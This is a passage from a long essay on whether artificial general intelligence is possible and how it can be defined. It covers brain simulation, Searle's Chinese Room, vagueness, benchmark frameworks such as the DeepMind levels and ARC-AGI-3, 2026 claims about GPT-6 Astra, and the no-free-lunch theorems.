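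One of Gandy's assumptions is that there is a limit on how fast information can travel, and relativity sets such a limit by forbidding faster-than-light signals. So the physics that rules out faster-than-light travel supports the case that a computer could simulate a brain.

None of this proves that the assumptions hold for brains, but there is no good evidence that they don't. Deutsch writes that he and most quantum computation researchers find it implausible that exotic physics explains what is special about the human brain. If Penrose were right, ordinary computers could not match people, but engineers might still build a different kind of machine that used the same physics as the brain.

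### Finite information and its cost

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein gave a reason to think that a brain holds only finite information. In 1981 he argued that if an object could hold too much, lowering it into a black hole would break the second law of thermodynamics. The most information that fits in a sphere of radius R containing energy E is

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a very small number that sets the scale of quantum effects. *Bekenstein bound*, an encyclopedia article, applies this to a brain of 1.5 kilograms, treated as a sphere 6.7 centimetres in radius. Its energy, from E = mc², is about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules, so the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

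If the brain and everything that reaches it in a lifetime contain only finite information, then a finite table could list every possible history of sights, sounds and other inputs, along with how likely the person would be to respond in each way. A program can contain any finite table, so some program would behave like that person, with its probabilities matched to any chosen precision. The argument works even if the laws of physics are uncomputable, just as a correct list of which of the first million programs stop must exist even if nobody knows how to fill it in.

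But the argument shows only that such a program is possible, and it would need an absurd amount of storage. Recording a single state at Bekenstein's limit, with one bit per silicon atom, would take more than 100 trillion tonnes of silicon, and the table would be vastly larger.

The same problem arises for conversation alone. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), also by Aaronson, considers a table that gives a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some maximum length. The table is finite, but its size grows exponentially with that length. A 30-character alphabet allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that nearly all of the table would be nonsense.

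The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that passing a conversational test proves little, because the answers might be memorised. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, responds to Block. Shieber had already argued in a longer paper that no memorising machine could pass. A real machine that converses well for long enough must work out most of its answers. Brains do this with 1.5 kilograms of tissue, so a far more compact method than the table exists, but the argument from finite information doesn't show what that method is.

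### How far brain emulation has got

The most direct test of the premise about simulation would be whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would map a brain's cells and connections in enough detail to run a working copy as software.

Researchers trying to simulate a brain started with a worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and simulations now reproduce parts of its behaviour, such as crawling, but not the whole animal. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how chemical signals change their behaviour.

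Fruit flies have given more encouraging results. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that respond to sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Tests on living flies agreed with most of the model's predictions.

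Brain mapping is far less advanced in mammals. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. That piece is roughly 1/500 the size of a whole mouse brain and less than a millionth the size of a human brain.

The fly results support the premise, because a program that leaves out almost all the chemistry still predicts some of the fly's behavior. The worm shows that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough. Neither result suggests that neurons do anything uncomputable, but a simulated feeding reflex is very far from a simulated human mind. The lack of a human brain emulation is evidence about the feasibility of only one route to AGI, and Aaronson doesn't expect AGI to arrive that way.

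### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson did, however, use a simulated brain to argue that superintelligence is a coherent idea. He imagined a copy of Einstein that runs a thousand times faster than the original and starts with the physics Einstein knew in 1904. It would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, since the decade between the two theories would shrink to less than four days. In a year it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his best. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, and asked whether they wouldn't soon dominate intellectual life.

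If nearly everyone would call this superintelligence, then the word has at least one clear example, and the concept is coherent even without a general definition. Aaronson concluded that whether anyone can achieve it is only an engineering question. That conclusion also assumes that a computer can simulate a brain, so a physicist who sided with Penrose could accept the concept and still deny that any computer will ever be superintelligent. The same argument applies to AGI if the extra speed is removed from the example.

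Pinker objected that speed isn't the same as quality. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster hardly helps. Scientists succeed by focusing on the tiny fraction of theories that are likely to be true, which takes judgement.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The simulated Einstein is a copy of the real one, so it already has whatever shortcuts he used, and it also runs faster. Aaronson had started from a real person to avoid assuming any talent that might turn out to be impossible. His argument is stronger than Pinker's, which applies to a blind search, because Einstein wasn't searching blindly.

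Pinker's argument about experiments was stronger. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the physical world, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already granted that his sped-up Einstein would wait an "excruciatingly long subjective time" for results. Some discoveries need less waiting than others. Mateus Araújo, commenting on the debate, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. But Einstein also knew of later failures to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, so faster thinking might have saved less than 43 years.

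The computer scientist Ernest Davis had a different doubt, about how much a sped-up scientist would achieve. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both atoms and Darwinian evolution, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. He thought a sped-up Einstein would have produced relativity within a week, but that nobody can be confident how much more he would have achieved. Aaronson accepted that a thousand years might have added little, but called that a radical view to adopt by default. These doubts don't affect the claim that a program could do what people already do.

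### Simulating a mind and having one

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle agrees that a computer could simulate the brain, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the stock market, but he denies that the mind is a program. He argues that a program only manipulates symbols according to their shape, whereas thoughts are about things.

In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room (1980), John Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for handling them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the book he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if it ran those instructions as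 a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and still wouldn't understand. Others suggested a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand. He argued that we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand, just as we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet.

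But some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated storm leaves the ground dry, while a simulated accountant who adds up a column of figures gets the real total. Philosophers still dispute whether understanding is more like the storm or the total. AGI is like the total on most definitions, because they concern the work a system can do. Gubrud didn't require consciousness, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI only by performance at economically valuable work. The room in Searle's story answers every question correctly, so it would pass any test of its work. His argument may show that such a machine would have no inner life, which would matter greatly for how people ought to treat it, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to fail at any task.

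Searle later added that something is a computer only relative to someone who reads its states as symbols. He said the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many patterns that some pattern matches the word processor WordStar, so by the usual definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. This would make it far too easy for "some program" to have human abilities, since a big enough wall would already be running that program. But he accepted that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal links between states, could probably exclude the wall. A test of performance also excludes it, because a wall doesn't answer questions.

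Deutsch's definition of AGI is stricter than OpenAI's, so a machine could meet OpenAI's without meeting his. In "Creative Blocks" he defines people by their ability to create new explanations and counts any program with that ability as a person. In his view, a program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people wouldn't qualify as an AGI, and shutting down a program that did qualify could amount to murder.

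### The body and culture

Some critics doubt that a brain is the right thing to copy. A brain that nobody ever spoke to would not learn a language or physics. Pinker noted in his exchange with Aaronson that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, because they need social context. A commenter on the debate wondered how many of Einstein's ideas depended on something he happened to see on a particular day. If many did, a simulated Einstein might need a simulated world too.

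This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the brain does everything alone, but parents, schools and streets are physical too, so the argument can include them. A machine could also learn by dealing with real people, or start as a copy of an adult who had already learned. After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except one eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking. His case suggests that the body matters more for acquiring general intelligence than for keeping it, but he had grown up with a working body, so it doesn't show that a mind could develop without one. If machines also have to learn through a body and a long upbringing, AGI will cost more to build, but this wouldn't make it impossible.

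### From a program that exists to one people can find

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that a suitable program exists, which may be little help in building one. In chess, for example, mathematicians can prove that a perfect strategy exists because the game is finite, but nobody knows what it is, or even whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Even without that strategy, chess programs play far better than any person, so engineers may not need to find the particular program that an existence proof describes.

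Deutsch was as firm about this gap as he was about the possibility of AGI. He wrote in 2012 that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, because nobody understood how people create explanations, and he thought the missing understanding was philosophical. A reader quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* disagreed at the time, pointing to new methods for reasoning about probabilities. Now that language models exist, Deutsch's claim is defensible only if they contribute nothing towards AGI in his strict sense.

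He was nevertheless optimistic that little was missing, perhaps only a single idea. He argued that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

This inference is weaker than it looks. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) replies to a similar argument, that AI will pass quickly from the level of the least able person to that of the most able because all human brains are so alike. Grace compares human brains to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. Repairing a slow one with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon, but getting from the first cars to a rocket car took about two centuries, and nearly all of that work has already gone into the slow one. Likewise, a few genetic changes may have turned an ape's brain into a human one, but evolution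 started with the ape's brain, which engineers don't have.

Evolution found human intelligence without foresight, but that is not enough to show that the search is reasonably easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere. Other animals' abilities are better evidence, because we could ask the question even if those abilities had never evolved. Crows and octopuses, for example, evolved flexible problem-solving separately from our ancestors, which suggests that at least part of the route to human intelligence was not a fluke.

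## The view that AGI is vague but still meaningful

People who accept that a machine could have human breadth of ability may still disagree about whether a particular machine has it. Some critics take this as proof that "AGI" means nothing. A more moderate view is that the word is vague, like "adult" or "mountain", but people can still use it to say things that are plainly true or plainly false.

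### Heaps and games

The standard puzzle about vagueness comes from ancient Greece, and later writers credited it to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC. It runs as follows:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So after 9,999 removals, a single grain is still a heap.

The conclusion is false, although both premises seem true. The same puzzle arises for AGI. Suppose a machine counts as AGI because it matches people at 10,000 intellectual tasks. It would surely still count if it lost the ability to write limericks, and losing any one further task would not seem to change that. If so, the machine would still be an AGI after losing every task but arithmetic, which would make a pocket calculator an AGI.

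A few philosophers have concluded that heaps don't exist. The same reasoning would rule out AGI, but also adults, mountains and everything else with a blurred boundary. Most philosophers instead reject the premise that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Timothy Williamson, for example, argues that there is an exact minimum number of grains in a heap, though nobody can find out what it is.

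Kit Fine's 1975 account is more useful for thinking about AGI. We could make "heap" precise in many acceptable ways, such as "at least 50 grains" or "at least 200 grains". A statement about heaps is true if it holds on all of these versions, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. Ten thousand grains are therefore a heap and one grain isn't, while for 100 grains the answer depends on which version we choose. The second premise is false because every version has a cut-off, although the cut-off differs between versions.

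The puzzle about heaps involves only one quantity, but a word can also be vague about which qualities matter. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), was "game". Chess has a winner, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall doesn't. Patience needs no opponent, and some dice games need no skill. Wittgenstein could find no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family.

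"AGI" is vague in both ways. People disagree about how much ability is enough and about whether to look at breadth, economic value or speed of learning. Fine's idea can cover both disagreements if we treat each serious definition as one acceptable way to make the word precise.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of AGI to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. "The Bay Area" is a fine destination at the start, but the travellers argue more about exactly where they are going as they get close.

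San Jose and San Francisco are both in the Bay Area, about 50 miles apart, which hardly matters at the start of a drive of more than 300 miles. But at Gilroy, a town to the south, San Jose is about 30 miles away and San Francisco about 80. The choice between them now matters much more because those 50 miles are most of the remaining drive to San Francisco, even though the destination is no vaguer than it was at the start.

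Irving's comparison explains how people could argue more about a meaningful term as AI improves. It doesn't prove that AGI is such a term, since people might argue just as much over a meaningless one. It also assumes that the possible destinations lie in roughly the same direction. That is less certain for AGI, because the compact machine Bach wants, which would have read less than a person, may require a different kind of research from a model trained on much of the internet.

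Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar picture to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s, each AI system could do only one thing, such as filter spam, and the cloud was so far away that researchers only needed to point towards it. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

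Toner blames the confusion over what AGI means on the uneven way AI has improved. If machines had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead their abilities are "jagged", with great strengths and surprising weaknesses, so a system could meet one definition years before another. She describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing, when one means a chatbot from 2025 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not.

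She recommends that anyone who expects AI to transform society name the event that would trigger the change. This could be the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research, is as adaptable as a person, no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or is conscious. People who only want to say that AI has a long way to go can talk about superintelligence, which she considers just as vague but still far enough away for that purpose.

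Irving's comparison suggests a reply. Travellers who reach Gilroy need a street address, but the Bay Area still exists, and someone in Los Angeles can go on using the name. Toner would agree with much of this, since she says that many useful concepts are fuzzy, including love and justice. Her complaint is about communication. It is a good reason to avoid using "AGI" without a definition when discussing current systems, but not a reason to think the definitions are meaningless. The terms she proposes instead would also need defining, since "as adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. But each of them does concern a single ability or event.

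### The DeepMind levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats AGI as a matter of degree, much as a thermometer measures how hot something is without settling where "hot" begins. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and arrives at six principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. These include judging what a system can do rather than how it does it, judging its potential whether or not anyone has put it to use, and defining several stages on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

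They rate a system's performance at one of six levels:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The 2025 revision of *Levels of AGI* renames level 4 "Exceptional". The framework also classifies each system as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as an example of a virtuoso narrow system. To be a "Competent AGI", a system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is harder than matching the typical adult, who can't draft a contract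 or debug a program. The original paper rated the leading chatbots as "Emerging AGI", and as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 revision still did not rate any system as Competent AGI.

The levels work well for disagreements about how much ability is enough, but do little to resolve which abilities count. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that the paper doesn't list the tasks or say how many a system must do to be general rather than narrow. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object to treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

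In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg proposed a way to fill the gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides human thinking into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The team would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then calculate the percentage of adults the system beats on each faculty. A system that scores below the median adult on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

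The published profiles describe imaginary systems, because good tests of several faculties, including attention and learning, don't exist yet. The human comparison group has also changed from skilled adults to adults with a secondary education, so a system could do well on the new scale and still not count as competent on the old one.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) gives the most precise definition so far. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI. The paper's list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The theory divides intelligence into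 broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones, and it has shaped most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. They divide these further, so that general knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Assessors give a system tasks adapted from human tests and add up the points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The results for two OpenAI models were as follows:

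| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

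These seem to be the newest scores available, as the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives results for no other models.

The total depends heavily on the decision to add the scores. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, yet its total was more than twice GPT-4's. If we instead used the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, both models would score zero, because each has a zero somewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same abilities in a way that exposes such gaps. Under either method, only a system with full marks on everything reaches 100, but the choice of method affects how close other systems appear to be.

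The threshold is also odd, because a typical educated adult might not reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people often have, not everything such people know collectively. But the sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a way of posing figures, in ancient sculpture. Few well-educated adults could answer all three, and many can't keep time to music, which is also one of the listed abilities. If a typical educated adult would score below 100, a machine could match that adult and still not count as AGI. Setting the threshold at the score such adults actually reach would fix this.

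### The claim that AGI arrived by February 2026

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already exists. They accept that general intelligence is vague, writing that it has no "bright line" test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). But they think we can recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

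They judge machines the way we judge other people, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They argue that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

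Much of the commentary is about what general intelligence does not require. A mind can be generally intelligent and still make mistakes, as people do. It doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. It doesn't need goals of its own, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

Some philosophers were not persuaded. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that the commentary dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, even though it defines AGI by a human standard, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Will Conner, another commenter, thought a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the commentary had barely argued otherwise. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from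 "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a model could have wide-ranging abilities and still fail the definition in OpenAI's charter. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that doing well on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence.

The commentary is right that a word can have clear cases without a sharp boundary, but this supports its conclusion only if language models are among the clear cases. They resemble people in some ways and calculators in others. Models that won olympiad medals but couldn't store new long-term memories look much more like borderline cases, so whether they count as AGI depends on the definition.

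### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The September claims about GPT-6 Astra came from businessmen, who offered less argument for them. The AGI Society records that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Huang's announcement was a short post that also mentioned how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train the model.

Huang has defined AGI in more than one way. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he and Nvidia have defined it as a system that earns top-tier scores on professional exams in many fields. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, adds that in March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and that he had declared its arrival twice before. The exam standard is much easier to meet. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the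 company standard would stay "a hypothetical" until an AI agent, or one person with an AI model, had built such a business.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had just spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6, not Astra, as it moved his old playlists from one music service to another. The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It judged that Astra now met the lowest of the four stages in its own definition of AGI, which it had published 13 months earlier, before seeing the result.

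The AGI Society went further and checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, beginning with Turing's imitation game. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. Another test was a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. According to Roytburg, the tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay.

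OpenAI reported uneven scores for Astra, with 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of automating work. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI said its proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

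### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Even on a single test, one model can get very different scores. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game state to the model and sends back its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but must decide what to put in them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that after each move, the harness discarded the private reasoning behind it. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

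The other harness, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. On the public version of the games, these features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. They made an even bigger difference for Astra when it did little reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter.

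ARC Prize treats the scores as measures of different things and now publishes both. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter tests the model with the memory features its maker designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But if the aim is to measure what the model can do by itself, some of the credit belongs to the software around it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, but admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

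With the adapter, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person, contrary to ARC Prize's prediction that people would remain more efficient than machines. Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. Earlier that year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

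ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. ARC Prize had given its warning about near-perfect scores before the result, which weakens any charge that it changed its standard afterward.

### What opposite verdicts show

By late 2026, informed people were giving opposite answers about the same systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that this disagreement reflects more than the youth of the field. He writes that definitions based on performance, on a profile of mental abilities and on learning efficiency are "not three estimates of one quantity", because each defines a different quantity. If so, better evidence about what machines can do will not settle the dispute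 by itself.

He tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold if AGI means beating people on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses the same well-educated adult but requires a match on every ability. It also fails under the DeepMind levels and definitions based on learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, the answer is unclear without evidence that machines are replacing workers. He concludes that nobody can judge the claim publicly until its supporters specify the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and who decides. He does not conclude that the claim is false or that AGI is incoherent.

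Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. One of his verdicts already looks dated. He counted learning efficiency against the claim partly because the best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on that series, although competition entries must run on far less computing power. New capabilities can therefore change the verdict under a particular definition, even if they can't show which definition to use.

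Whether the split shows that AGI is incoherent depends on whether the definitions agree about the clearest cases. A calculator and AlphaGo fail all the definitions that Aguilera Briones scored, provided that nobody picks the tasks to suit those systems. A machine would satisfy all the definitions if it learned any intellectual job as fast as a person, did it as well and as cheaply for years without supervision, and got full marks on every test of mental ability. Astra lies between these cases, so on Fine's account "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker chooses a definition. Someone who calls Astra AGI by one definition doesn't contradict someone who denies that it is AGI by another.

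This defence doesn't cover every definition. Toner quotes one by Pennachin and Goertzel that requires a program to have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". People could agree about everything such a machine does and still disagree about whether it feels anything. If AGI requires an inner life, there may be no clear example of a machine that qualifies, and the objection that nobody could recognise AGI becomes much stronger.

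Medicine offers a precedent for criteria that stop applying to the same cases. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity almost always stopped within minutes of one another, so it rarely mattered which of them defined death. Then ventilators began to keep some patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead, and people still argue about some cases. Hospitals and courts needed a more exact rule, but nobody decided that "death" had never meant anything.

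Uneven progress has made AGI harder to define, roughly as ventilators did with death. The Harvard committee that redefined death did not sell ventilators, but those who define AGI may profit from the definition. Aguilera Briones wants every definition to come with a record of who wrote it, who profits from a verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the standard. Such a record would matter for Astra, because Huang's company sells the chips that trained it and Brockman's company sells the model.

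Irving's comparison also has a limit that works in AGI's favour, since one machine can meet several definitions at once, while a driver can't be in both San Jose and San Francisco. If the disagreement is mostly ordinary vagueness, it should shrink again as systems also meet the stricter definitions. If people still disagree about a machine that meets every performance-based definition, they will probably be disagreeing about consciousness or about what they value.

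## Whether generality can be defined mathematically

Legg and Hutter's formula for measuring general intelligence was already fifteen years old when Pinker complained that no logician had described an ideal general intelligence. Others have since proposed alternatives. A theorem from the 1990s poses a problem for all of them because it seems to rule out general problem-solvers.

### The no free lunch theorem

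Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. By a problem they meant a function f that gives a value to each of a finite number of points. A search method looks at the points one at a time, never returns to one it has tried, and may use the values so far to decide where to look next. For any two methods a and b, and any number of looks m,

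Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where d is a list of values the search might find, P is the probability of finding it, and each sum runs over every possible function f. Any score for a search depends only on the values it finds, so every method has the same average score.

The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, each with a value of 0 or 1. That allows four functions. Suppose a searcher wants to find a 1 at the first look:

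| Value at A | Value at B | Score if A comes first | Score if B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **1/2** |

Each order does better on one function, and they tie on the other two. Choosing the first point by coin toss also gives an average of a half, and after two looks every method has checked both points.

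Learning has the same problem. If a learner sees a 1 at A and must guess the value at B, two functions fit what it has seen, and they give different values at B. Guessing the same value again is therefore right as often as guessing the opposite. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the general result by counting the possible situations in which an algorithm makes a given amount of error. That number is the same for every learning algorithm.

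Scientists often compare methods by testing them on held-back data, then keep the one that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concludes that, averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who kept the worst method would do just as well on new cases.

### Why a structured world escapes it

In the example, the averages match only because the functions 0, 1 and 1, 0 count equally. Suppose instead that the value never drops from A to B, which rules out 1, 0. If the other three functions are equally likely, looking at A first scores 1/3 on average and looking at B first scores 2/3.

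Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling any function's values among the points always produces another function in the set. The set of three fails because swapping the values of the function 0, 1 gives 1, 0, which is missing from the set. Sets that meet the condition become rare as the number of points grows. With two points, 7 of the 15 possible sets of functions meet it, but with four points only 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint argue in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

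A world in which every function was equally likely would consist almost entirely of noise. One measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of 0s and 1s. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Photographs, by contrast, often compress to a small fraction of their size. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share much structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well.

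Wolpert warns that pointing to structure isn't enough. A method's average performance is the sum, over all functions, of each function's probability times how well the method does on it, so the method has to suit the actual probabilities. Someone who knows only that the functions 0, 1 and 1, 0 are not equally likely still can't tell which point to try first.

Any learner must therefore assume something about the world. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that it is circular to justify such an assumption by saying that learning from experience has always worked, because that argument is itself an inference from experience. The philosopher David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century, and it affects people as much as machines. A brain would learn nothing useful from pure noise either, so the theorem gives no reason to think that machines can't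 match human breadth.

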